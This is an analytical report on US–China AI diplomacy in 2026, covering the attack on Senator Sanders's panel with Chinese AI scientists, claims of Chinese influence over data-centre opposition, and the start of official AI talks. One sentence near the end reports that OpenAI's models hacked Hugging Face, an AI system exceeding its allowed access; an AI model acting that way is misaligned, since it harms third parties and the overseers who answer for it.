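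The evidence suggests that the losses would be uneven. Researchers of Chinese descent reported widespread fear, and those in engineering and computer science were especially wary of federal grants. Retired generals and diplomats don't apply for those grants, and foundations pay for much of Track II, so the new funding rules would leave many dialogues unaffected. Dialogues might therefore continue with more former officials and fewer working scientists, which could make them easier to defend in Congress but less useful to governments that want technical help.

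The decline in scientific ties did not prevent official talks on AI. Joint AI research peaked in 2019, and the two governments held their first official meeting on AI five years later. Governments may need official talks more when their scientists have stopped talking to each other, because they have fewer other ways to learn what the rival is doing. The data can't show whether talks would have started earlier or covered more if the ties had lasted.

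Organisers of dialogues could provide better evidence than any database of papers, because they know whom they invited each year, who refused and sometimes why. If refusals rose after a public attack, and rose most among people with federal grants or Chinese relatives, that would be direct evidence that fewer people were willing to take part. Nobody seems to have published such records, perhaps because a list of people who considered going to Beijing could be misused.

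## The attack on the April 2026 Capitol panel with Chinese AI scientists

Most of the pressure on researchers came through grants, letters to universities and criminal cases. When a US senator invited two Chinese scientists to discuss AI risk in April 2026, the backlash was mainly public accusation, much of it made before any panelist had spoken.

### The panel

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who has twice run for the Democratic presidential nomination, hosted the discussion at the US Capitol on the evening of 29 April. It lasted about 75 minutes, and anyone could watch it live online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Two of the speakers work in North America: Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and David Krueger,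 an AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

The other two joined by video from China. Xue Lan is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Zeng Yi is a member of the same committee and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The audience in the room was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

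In the transcript included in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue called international efforts on AI fragmented and blamed uncertainty about the risks, technology that changes faster than rules do, and geopolitical rivalry. He wanted people to drop the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the United States and China. He proposed "safe zones" in which scientists from both countries would develop safety standards, technology and protocols together, and wanted the two governments to help poorer countries get access to AI.

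Zeng said nobody has scientific evidence of how to keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) safe, and that the world isn't ready for it. He thought a mathematical guarantee of perfect safety might be impossible, so researchers should aim for as much safety as they can get before moving on. He also opposed letting AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. He said scientists should stay independent enough to tell the truth, and that governments now needed measures specific enough to carry out.

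Most of this was quite general. Neither guest asked the United States to adopt Chinese rules, and neither mentioned data centres, which became a large part of the argument about the event.

### What the critics said

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and a leading figure in the administration's AI policy, posted on X before the event that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI." According to Domino Theory, he compared this to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, the late socialist president of Venezuela. He said the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard."

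Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus when Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, posted about the panel two days before it took place. Fox News quotes him as complaining that Sanders now wanted to "hand them a seat at the table." The same article quotes Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute think tank, who respected Sanders's worries about AI but thought they were overstated. He objected to discussing them in partnership with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party."

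In a television clip that was circulating on the morning of the panel, Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called the host, Sanders, a communist and "a threat to national security" and brought up a Cold War visit to the Soviet Union. The left-wing blog Crooks and Liars quotes him at length in *House Intelligence Chair Calls Bernie Sanders A 'Threat To National Security'* (2026). Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, called the decision to host the panel "crazy" because of China's history of espionage and theft of intellectual property, according to Fox's summary of an interview with him.

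Some of the criticism came from business. *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, Stoll's article in the conservative Daily Wire, reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning." It also quotes Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence contractor Palantir, as saying that China was "desperate to use the left" to slow America down.

After hearing the speakers, the Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation on AI a dangerous fantasy. Pekingnology quotes the editorial as saying that the two academics had "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails." That description is loose. Xue listed UN bodies among the efforts he considered fragmented, and Zeng recalled briefing the Security Council, but neither proposed giving the UN power over American AI.

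Bessent, Harrigan, Sobolik and Crawford all spoke before the panel, so they can't have been reacting to what the guests proposed there. That makes their remarks better evidence of hostility to the contact itself than the later editorials, although the four may also have been objecting to the topic or to Sanders's views on it, which everyone already knew.

### How well the objections hold up

The guests have links to the Chinese state, and Sanders mentioned their committee posts when he introduced them. Some critics exaggerated those links. Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026), by Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to Trump, describes the two academics as top AI officials. According to Xue, their committee wrote principles for general guidance, and binding rules came from laws and regulations. Stoll links Tsinghua to China's military and cyber-espionage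 but does not connect either guest to that work.

As with the Soviet delegates to Pugwash, links to the state make guests more useful as a channel to their government but less free to speak. Sanders asked the guests about regulation, children and the lessons of history, but not about surveillance or censorship, and neither was likely to answer frankly on a public livestream. The panel didn't address Butler's argument in *Bernie the Dupe*, a Wall Street Journal opinion column, that a government that uses advanced technology to repress minorities can't be a reliable partner on AI.

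Harrigan's complaint about a seat at the table is weaker, because a panel cannot make decisions and senators can ignore what they hear. Bessent's disagreement with the guests was more serious, because he wanted the United States to set the global standard alone, while Xue wanted American and Chinese scientists to develop standards together. They would disagree about this even if Xue had no government post.

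Bessent had some reason to be wary. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review argues that Beijing sees the power to write the rules as geopolitical leverage, and cites Beijing's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xue's suggestion about helping poorer countries would fit that strategy, whatever his own motives. But the column also argues that the two countries need guardrails both can accept, and that the goal can't be to get China to accept American rules.

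The fear of leaks makes little sense for a livestreamed event, since the public could hear anything the Americans told the Chinese guests. Crawford's own list of the ways China gets American AI does not include public discussions. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), published eight days before the panel, lists smuggling, remote access to US technology, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

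On the day of the panel, two other Republican senators wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. Their letter, published by Senator Jim Banks' office as *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), doesn't mention the panel and is mainly about insiders and hackers stealing model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The senators also ask each company how many Chinese nationals it employs, a question that might worry researchers who have done nothing wrong.

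Leaks would be a bigger concern in private technical meetings. On 11 May, Senator Bernie Sanders called for allowing top scientists to "share technical information" and agree on red lines for dangerous AI behaviour (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). Participants would need rules about what they could disclose, since a test for a dangerous ability might also help someone build that ability.

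Grogan charged that the guests' presence legitimised China's approach to AI. A Lawfare article argues a related point more carefully. It warns that China's proposals for global AI governance could export anti-democratic values, and says democracies should offer an alternative based on fundamental rights and free expression, which they have so far failed to do. At the panel, Xue described Chinese regulation as balanced, with "weaknesses and problems here and there," and nobody challenged him. Including a critic of Chinese censorship on the panel would have answered much of this objection, though the guests might then have declined the invitation.

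Sanders responded by telling reporters on the day of the panel that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could do the same, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). This is a good answer to anyone who thinks all contact with China is wrong. But a critic could reply that a senator who hosts a livestream gives away a platform without bargaining for something in return, as a president would. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that promotes AI safety to conservatives, took a similar position. He says in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) that the US government must talk to China about AI "from a position of strength." People with this view may attack an unofficial panel and still support official talks.

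Several critics also thought that talk of safety mainly serves to slow American companies. Yet Zeng's warning about superintelligence applied equally to Chinese developers, and Tegmark argued that neither government would want to lose control to a machine, so the two could cooperate without trusting each other. According to the column in Jewish World Review, Chinese officials similarly fear that Washington will use AI safety as a reason to restrict China, as it has used national security. Because people in both capitals suspect the other side of using safety to gain an advantage, the suspicion alone is weak evidence of who would gain from an agreement.

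### The data-centre moratorium

The charge of slowing American companies applies much more strongly to another of Sanders's projects. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed a wider set of rules. The bill would not require China to stop building. According to Fox News, Sanders's office said the bill was meant to "slow down the development of AI."

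The bill does try to limit that advantage. It would restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without laws that protect workers, the environment and humanity from AI, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It isn't obvious whether China's existing rules would meet that standard.

Sanders was promoting the moratorium when he hosted the panel, so hostility to it is hard to separate from hostility to contact with the Chinese scientists. A few critics talked mostly about one or the other.

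| Critic | On contact with the Chinese scientists | On Sanders's AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Warner, Democratic senator (a month before the panel) | Nothing | Called the moratorium "idiocy" that would give China an edge |
| Michael Sobolik | Opposed discussing AI with the Chinese Communist Party | Thought the concerns overstated but respected them |
| Pat Harrigan | Said it would give China a "seat at the table" | Nothing in the remarks quoted by Fox News |
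| Scott Bessent | Objected to advice from "foreign nationals" | Contrasted the event with "harnessing American innovation" |
| Joe Grogan | Said it legitimised China's approach | Called blanket opposition to data centres "surrender" |

Warner's example shows that the moratorium could draw criticism even without Chinese guests, and Sobolik's shows that the guests could draw it largely on their own. Most of the other critics objected to both. It would help separate the two effects to compare this panel with one where Sanders hosted European scientists, or where a senator who was not promoting a moratorium hosted the same Chinese scientists.

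NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* argues that the attack's real target was regulation. Nathan Leamer, one of the panel's attackers, runs Build American AI and called the event an "anti innovation party" with guests from "CCP-controlled organizations." Leading the Future, a political fund, backs his group. The fund's backers include Andreessen's firm, Lonsdale and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million. NonZero argues that making supporters of regulation look unpatriotic discourages both international agreements and domestic rules, either of which could reduce the companies' revenue.

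That plausibly explains Leamer's motives, and perhaps Andreessen's, but it doesn't obviously explain Sobolik's or Harrigan's. An argument can also be right even if someone profits from it. Similarly, when the Washington Post's editorial board called another of Sanders's AI proposals his worst idea yet, a reply quoted by Common Dreams pointed out that the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is spending $200 billion on AI and robotics. Readers should know about that investment, but it doesn't settle whether the proposal was good.

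### The charge that China drives opposition to data centres

A related accusation is that the panel was part of a Chinese campaign against American data centres. Claims of such a campaign were spreading before April. In March, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, suggested that China would use America's free press to turn people against data centres. After the panel, Sam Lyman, a former adviser and chief speechwriter to Bessent, published a report on the subject for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin.

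According to Domino Theory, Lyman mainly argues that Chinese state media warn Americans about the dangers of data centres while the Chinese state pays up to half the energy costs of its own. He also accuses left-wing groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American millionaire living in Shanghai, of repeating Chinese talking points. This is reasonable evidence of hypocrisy and of what Beijing wants, but it doesn't show that Beijing changed anyone's mind. Samm Sacks, who studies US–China technology policy, told Semafor that Chinese state media were probably exploiting arguments that Americans were already making.

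Grogan cites a different claim, from the American Energy Institute, that 12 organisations opposed to data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. Those donors aren't necessarily Chinese, and the organisations may have received the money for work other than opposing data centres.

The best evidence of Chinese activity comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which announced on 10 June that the company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group had written comments and made images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) reports that the operators prompted ChatGPT in Chinese, posed as Americans and posted the results on X with links to genuine news stories. They probably worked for a private Chinese company whose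 clients were provincial governments.

So the covert operation was real, but OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout," meaning the posts had hardly spread beyond the accounts that published them. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) likewise reports that the campaigns don't appear to have been effective. OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if people saw opposition to them as foreign, so its finding that the campaign had little reach is fairly credible.

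Many Americans also have ordinary reasons to dislike data centres near their homes. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 65% opposed new ones in their community. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, doubted that anyone could win over AI's many critics by telling them the Chinese Communist Party had paid for their opinions. Domino Theory also cites a Wired report that Leamer's group, Build American AI, pays influencers to promote AI and stir up fear of China.

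Critics still linked the operation to the panel. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* goes furthest, alleging that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" the campaign against data centres through Sanders. Rosen's milder *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (AEI, 2026) describes Sanders's help to China as unwitting and accepts that the operation had little effect, but argues that OpenAI's findings make the decision to host the panel look even worse. The findings do not mention Xue, Zeng or the panel, and an operation that posts fake comments under false names has little in common with two named professors answering questions on a public livestream.

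The accusation matters for unofficial dialogue because it has led to calls for investigations. In June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate. *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reports that in September two House committee chairmen urged the Internal Revenue Service to examine China-linked funding, accusing the Chinese Communist Party of working through tax-exempt organisations. Their targets were groups involved in the fight over data centres. But many organisers of Track II dialogues are also tax-exempt nonprofits, and some have Chinese partners by design, so they could reasonably worry about being targeted next.

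### Comparison with the 1961 conclusions

Some of these objections closely resemble the Senate staff's 15 conclusions about Pugwash in 1961. In both cases, critics said that a Communist state was behind the foreign guests, that the Americans didn't understand whom they were dealing with, and that the real purpose was to change US policy. Butler himself compares Sanders to Henry Wallace, the former vice president who opposed confrontation with the Soviet Union. He accepts that the two superpowers cooperated to some extent on limiting nuclear weapons, but argues that only American strength made the Soviets comply.

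The charge of secrecy could not apply this time, since anyone could watch the panel. The critics also had less power over the scientists than the subcommittee that ordered Linus Pauling in 1960 to hand over names under threat of contempt. They mostly wrote posts and gave interviews. Despite its title, NonZero's article acknowledges that the comparison with McCarthyism has limits, because Leamer hasn't tried to get anyone fired and fear of China isn't as intense as fear of Soviet communism was. Its greater concern is that people of Chinese ancestry in the US technology industry may find it riskier to take a position on AI in this atmosphere.

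### Why quieter meetings seem to draw less fire

In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. It also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the discussions included the possibility of coordinating international efforts to slow the development of more powerful systems. Google DeepMind has also joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

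The Concordia visit looked easier to attack than the Sanders panel because the meetings were private, one of them took place inside a leading AI company, and the visitors discussed slowing AI down. Yet the visit and the 2024 dialogue on military AI in Thailand both seem to have drawn little criticism. This judgement is tentative because hostile letters can stay private and minor attacks are easy to miss. Critics also had little time to react to the Concordia visit, which Politico reported only on 18 November.

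Publicity can be only part of the explanation. The panel had an announced date, a livestream and a provocative title, so critics could prepare for it, but the press covered the other two meetings as well. Sanders is also one of the best-known politicians in the country, a socialist with a long record that opponents can quote, and attacking him helps Republicans in a way that attacking a little-known researcher would not. Crawford's comments were almost entirely about Sanders. The Thailand group, by contrast, included retired general Jack Shanahan. The timing may also have mattered, since Trump was due to meet Xi about two weeks after the panel.

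These explanations all predict the same pattern, so three events aren't enough to tell which matters most. A public event with a Republican host would help distinguish them, as would a private meeting organised by someone as controversial as Sanders. The first was at least conceivable. On the day of the panel, Tegmark also appeared on the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who is alarmed about AI and deeply hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. Bannon would have been an unlikely host for Xue and Zeng, but his endorsement of such a meeting would have given it far more political cover than Sanders's.

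The attacks did not deter Sanders. He cited the panel when he welcomed the plan for Trump and Xi to discuss AI in May, and in September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Other Democrats moved closer to his position on diplomacy. In April, Responsible Statecraft had described him as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on AI risk. By 18 September, a group of House Democrats was publicly urging the administration to pursue it, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). However, they wanted talks between governments, which are politically safer than inviting Chinese scientists to the Capitol.

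## From unofficial to official US–China AI talks, 2019–2026

American and Chinese experts had been meeting to discuss AI for more than four years before their governments did. The governments met once and agreed two years later to resume talks, about two weeks after critics attacked the Sanders panel. Most of the documents that would explain these decisions are still secret, but we can use the dates and public statements to partly test the claims that backlash discourages engagement and that unofficial talks lay the groundwork for official ones.

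| Date | Unofficial contact | Official contact |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University begin a dialogue on AI and security | – |
| November 2023 | – | Biden and Xi agree in California to hold talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Americans and Chinese meet in Thailand on military AI | First official meeting on AI, in Geneva |
| November 2024 | – | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear weapons |
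| April 2026 | Bernie Sanders hosts two Chinese AI scientists by video | – |
| May 2026 | – | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to open a government dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | – | Officials discuss AI in New York, and the governments announce a dialogue and an incident channel |
| October 2026 | Concordia AI visits OpenAI | – |
| November 2026 | – | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |

### Geneva and the two-year gap

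John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side through Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). They published a joint article in 2020 on reducing the risks of AI.

The official meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024 was mostly "setting up the table", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both governments described it as constructive, but they issued no joint statement and agreed on no project. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about US export controls on AI chips.

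The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials who specialised in AI safety. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, with support from the science ministry and technology regulators. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted to manage specific risks.

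In November 2024 the White House announced that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with this agreement and reports that the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

Backlash against unofficial contact does not obviously explain the gap in official talks. Biden's officials had eight months after Geneva to hold a second meeting and did not. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration was lukewarm about AI safety talks and cared more about chips and computing power. The attack on the Sanders panel came only when the gap was nearly over. Fear of criticism at home might still have played some part, but no public document appears to show it.

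### Three summits in 2026

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the second day, Bessent told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking." Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, that the plan was to agree on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments. Trump sounded less committed, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that they were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other."

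Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about 18. On 20 September, he and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty, and that Greer said export controls on chips were not up for discussion.

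Xi then visited Washington, and late on 25 September the White House announced the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). They included a channel for reporting incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council published almost the same text but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither government explained what would count as an incident (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

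Trump kept publicly rejecting AI controls while his officials negotiated. He told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, takes this as an early sign that the administration's public position did not match its private diplomacy. In October, Trump reportedly rejected further calls to work with China on AI safety.

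In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again rejected global regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two leaders were friendly, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

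A day later, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first described the agreement as covering any military decision and then as covering only major military actions, so its exact scope is unclear.

### Whether the new dialogue has met

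China counts one meeting of the new dialogue so far. A commerce ministry spokesman said on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the latest round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent described that meeting, held in New York, as focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The announcements after Xi's visit promised a "next" exchange, which implies that one had already taken place. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) puts the next round in November.

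It is less clear whether the November round happened. After the New York meeting, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to communicate about incidents, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, but neither government seems to have published an account of a separate session by early December. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may be counting the leaders' conversation as the November round.

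There has been one confirmed session of official talks, led by trade and finance officials as part of a negotiation about tariffs and critical minerals. It shows that official talks began, but it is a modest achievement and weak evidence that backlash had no effect.

### Bessent as critic and negotiator

Bessent announced the talks 15 days after the panel he had criticised for giving "foreign nationals" a say in American AI policy. The plan was already public by 11 May, when Sanders welcomed it. Officials usually need more than two weeks to prepare a summit, so they had probably been discussing AI with the Chinese before the panel. The attack on the panel evidently didn't stop the talks, but it may have come too late to affect the decision to hold them.

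Bessent's attack on the panel is compatible with his support for official talks. In May he told CNBC that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead. Like other critics of the panel, he could want the government to bargain from strength without wanting a senator to host Chinese experts. Attacking the panel might also have helped him by making it harder to accuse him of being naive about China, though there's no evidence that he planned it that way.

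The chilling claim assumes that officials see critics attack private citizens and fear the same treatment. Bessent was himself one of the critics, so this case is a poor test of the claim. Backlash seems more likely to deter lower-ranking officials, such as a government specialist in AI testing who would have to compare methods with Chinese counterparts and might later have to explain this to a congressional committee. No public evidence shows whether any such person held back.

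A single case is also weak evidence about moderate effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that talks have a 90% chance of starting if backlash has no effect, and that someone initially gives even odds to the claim that backlash makes talks less likely. The stronger the effect they had in mind, the more the start of talks should lower their confidence in that claim.

| Version of the chilling claim | Chance that talks start despite backlash | Belief in the claim before the talks | Belief in the claim after the talks |
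|---|---|---|---|
| Backlash usually prevents talks | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Backlash makes talks somewhat less likely | 70% | 50% | about 44% |

The last column again comes from Bayes' rule, which gives 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9) for the milder version. The start of the talks is strong evidence against the idea that backlash usually prevents them, at least under this administration, but it barely affects the idea that backlash makes them somewhat less likely. It also provides almost no evidence about what would happen under a dovish president, who would have more to fear from backlash according to the hawk-and-dove models.

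Suspicion of private contact with China was high again in November, this time because The New York Times had reported that US security services suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that the relationship had compromised national security or company secrets. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the subject.

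Three days before the Shenzhen summit, however, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. The scandal may have made the administration stricter about technology without making it less willing to talk, although the department could have planned the rule months earlier.

### Did backlash narrow the agenda?

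Backlash might have narrowed the agenda of the talks without ending them. Bessent's narrow aim in May was to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, which requires little restraint from either government in its own AI development. The speakers at the Sanders panel had wanted much more, including joint safety standards. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had also hinted at a broader agenda before the summit when he called for a "race to the top" on safety.

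But Bessent's list of subjects grew over the next six months.

| When Bessent spoke | What he said the two governments would discuss or had agreed |
|---|---|
| 14 May | Best practices for keeping powerful models from non-state actors |
| After the 20 September meeting | Runaway AI agents, non-state actors and a channel for serious incidents |
| 10 November | Testing models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and the incident channel |
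| 20 November | Human involvement in military decisions |

The attack on the panel probably did not make loss of control over AI too embarrassing to discuss with China, since Bessent mentioned runaway agents within five months. A more likely reason for the change is that over the summer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Now Finance reports that Bessent brought up the incident in the same interview and held OpenAI's management responsible for it.

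Bessent did not propose common rules, limits on development or a mutual pause, which are close to what critics of the panel had objected to. "Exchanging best practices" lets each government keep its own rules. Backlash could have narrowed the talks, but the agenda is equally consistent with officials never having wanted broader ones. Trump's stated reason was competition with China, and Bessent's dislike of foreign standards seems to have been sincere, so critics did not need to pressure them into this position.

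An internal paper like the 1964 note advising against a presidential greeting to Pugwash could settle the matter, but any such papers on AI will probably not be released for decades.

Officials deliberately left out chip controls, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. This limited the talks, and domestic politics probably contributed to the omission. But the pressure came from people who opposed selling advanced technology to China, and it would have existed even if American and Chinese scientists had never met.

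### Reactions in Congress

Democrats mostly wanted Trump to go further. In mid-September, House Democrats were circulating a letter from Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona asking Trump to lead an international effort to set AI rules (Gold, 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*). Four days later, Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee publicised a separate appeal, led by Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, for AI diplomacy with China.

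Seventeen Democratic senators then asked for more than either government was offering. They wanted a formal agreement with China on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development.

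These letters count against the claim that backlash has a chilling effect. Five months after the backlash against Sanders, 17 senators signed a proposal at least as ambitious as his. The backlash did not deter them, although they were asking a Republican president to hold the talks, which is politically safer than hosting Chinese scientists themselves. They also had industry support by then. That same week, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules on AI.

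Support for AI talks did not mean support for Trump's dealings with Xi in general. On 23 September Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about the summit. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Democrats pressuring the president during a debate in Washington over chip exports. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) reports a sharp divide in the Senate that also covered trade, religious freedom and Beijing's alleged repression of critics abroad. A senator can reasonably want tighter chip controls to limit what China can build and still support an incident hotline to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

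Republican opposition to the AI dialogue itself is harder to find. The members of Congress who attacked the April panel do not seem to have publicly criticized the dialogue in a similar way. If contact with Chinese officials over AI were objectionable in itself, they should have objected to the dialogue too.

Their silence could mean Trump and Bessent's hawkish records reassured them, or it could reflect ordinary party loyalty. Kreps and colleagues found party loyalty just as hard to separate from hawkishness in their study of arms control treaties. Some Republicans may have thought a hotline too small a matter to fight the president over, and others may have complained in private.

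A few former officials had prepared a defence in case critics attacked. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, they argued in July that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument seems well suited to people who distrust Beijing, and it might give a dovish administration political cover, though the Trump administration hardly needed it.

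### Did officials use unofficial work?

Organisers and participants say their dialogues helped, but they have an interest in saying so. The independent evidence consists mainly of ideas that appeared in unofficial circles before they appeared in official statements.

The incident channel is the best candidate for an idea that moved from unofficial to official talks. On 12 May Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, published a proposal for "narrow, issue-specific" cooperation that included ways to communicate about AI incidents. Xiao warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The proposal also suggested technical exchanges on safety testing and talks on terminology. AI Safety China summarises it alongside a similar proposal by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University for the two countries to share information on safety incidents and on how they evaluate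 models. By November, Bessent had adopted both the channel and the exchange on testing. CISS is also the Chinese partner in the Brookings dialogue, so the idea came from someone at the centre of the unofficial contacts.

However, the Americans proposed the channel in New York, so the idea would have had to reach the US Treasury from Chinese experts or from Americans who had met them, and nobody has shown that it did. A hotline is also an obvious proposal, since Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the Security Council for a global alert system three days after Bessent made his proposal. The people who made these similar suggestions within months of each other were most likely all reacting to the same events.

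The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons is similarly hard to attribute to unofficial talks. It concerned military AI, a main interest of the Brookings dialogue for years. But the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in decisions on nuclear use, so American officials could have taken the idea from their own policy. Unofficial contacts may have done more to persuade the Chinese side, but only Chinese records or recollections could show that.

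Shared phrases can also be misleading. When Xi said at the White House that AI should always be "under human control", the phrase was already part of Chinese policy. China's national expert committee on AI governance, whose chair, Xue Lan, was a guest at the Sanders panel, had used nearly the same phrase in a set of ethical norms in 2021. Roytburg heard in Xi's remark an echo of what speakers had told the Security Council a day earlier, but the closer link is between a Chinese expert body and China's own leaders.

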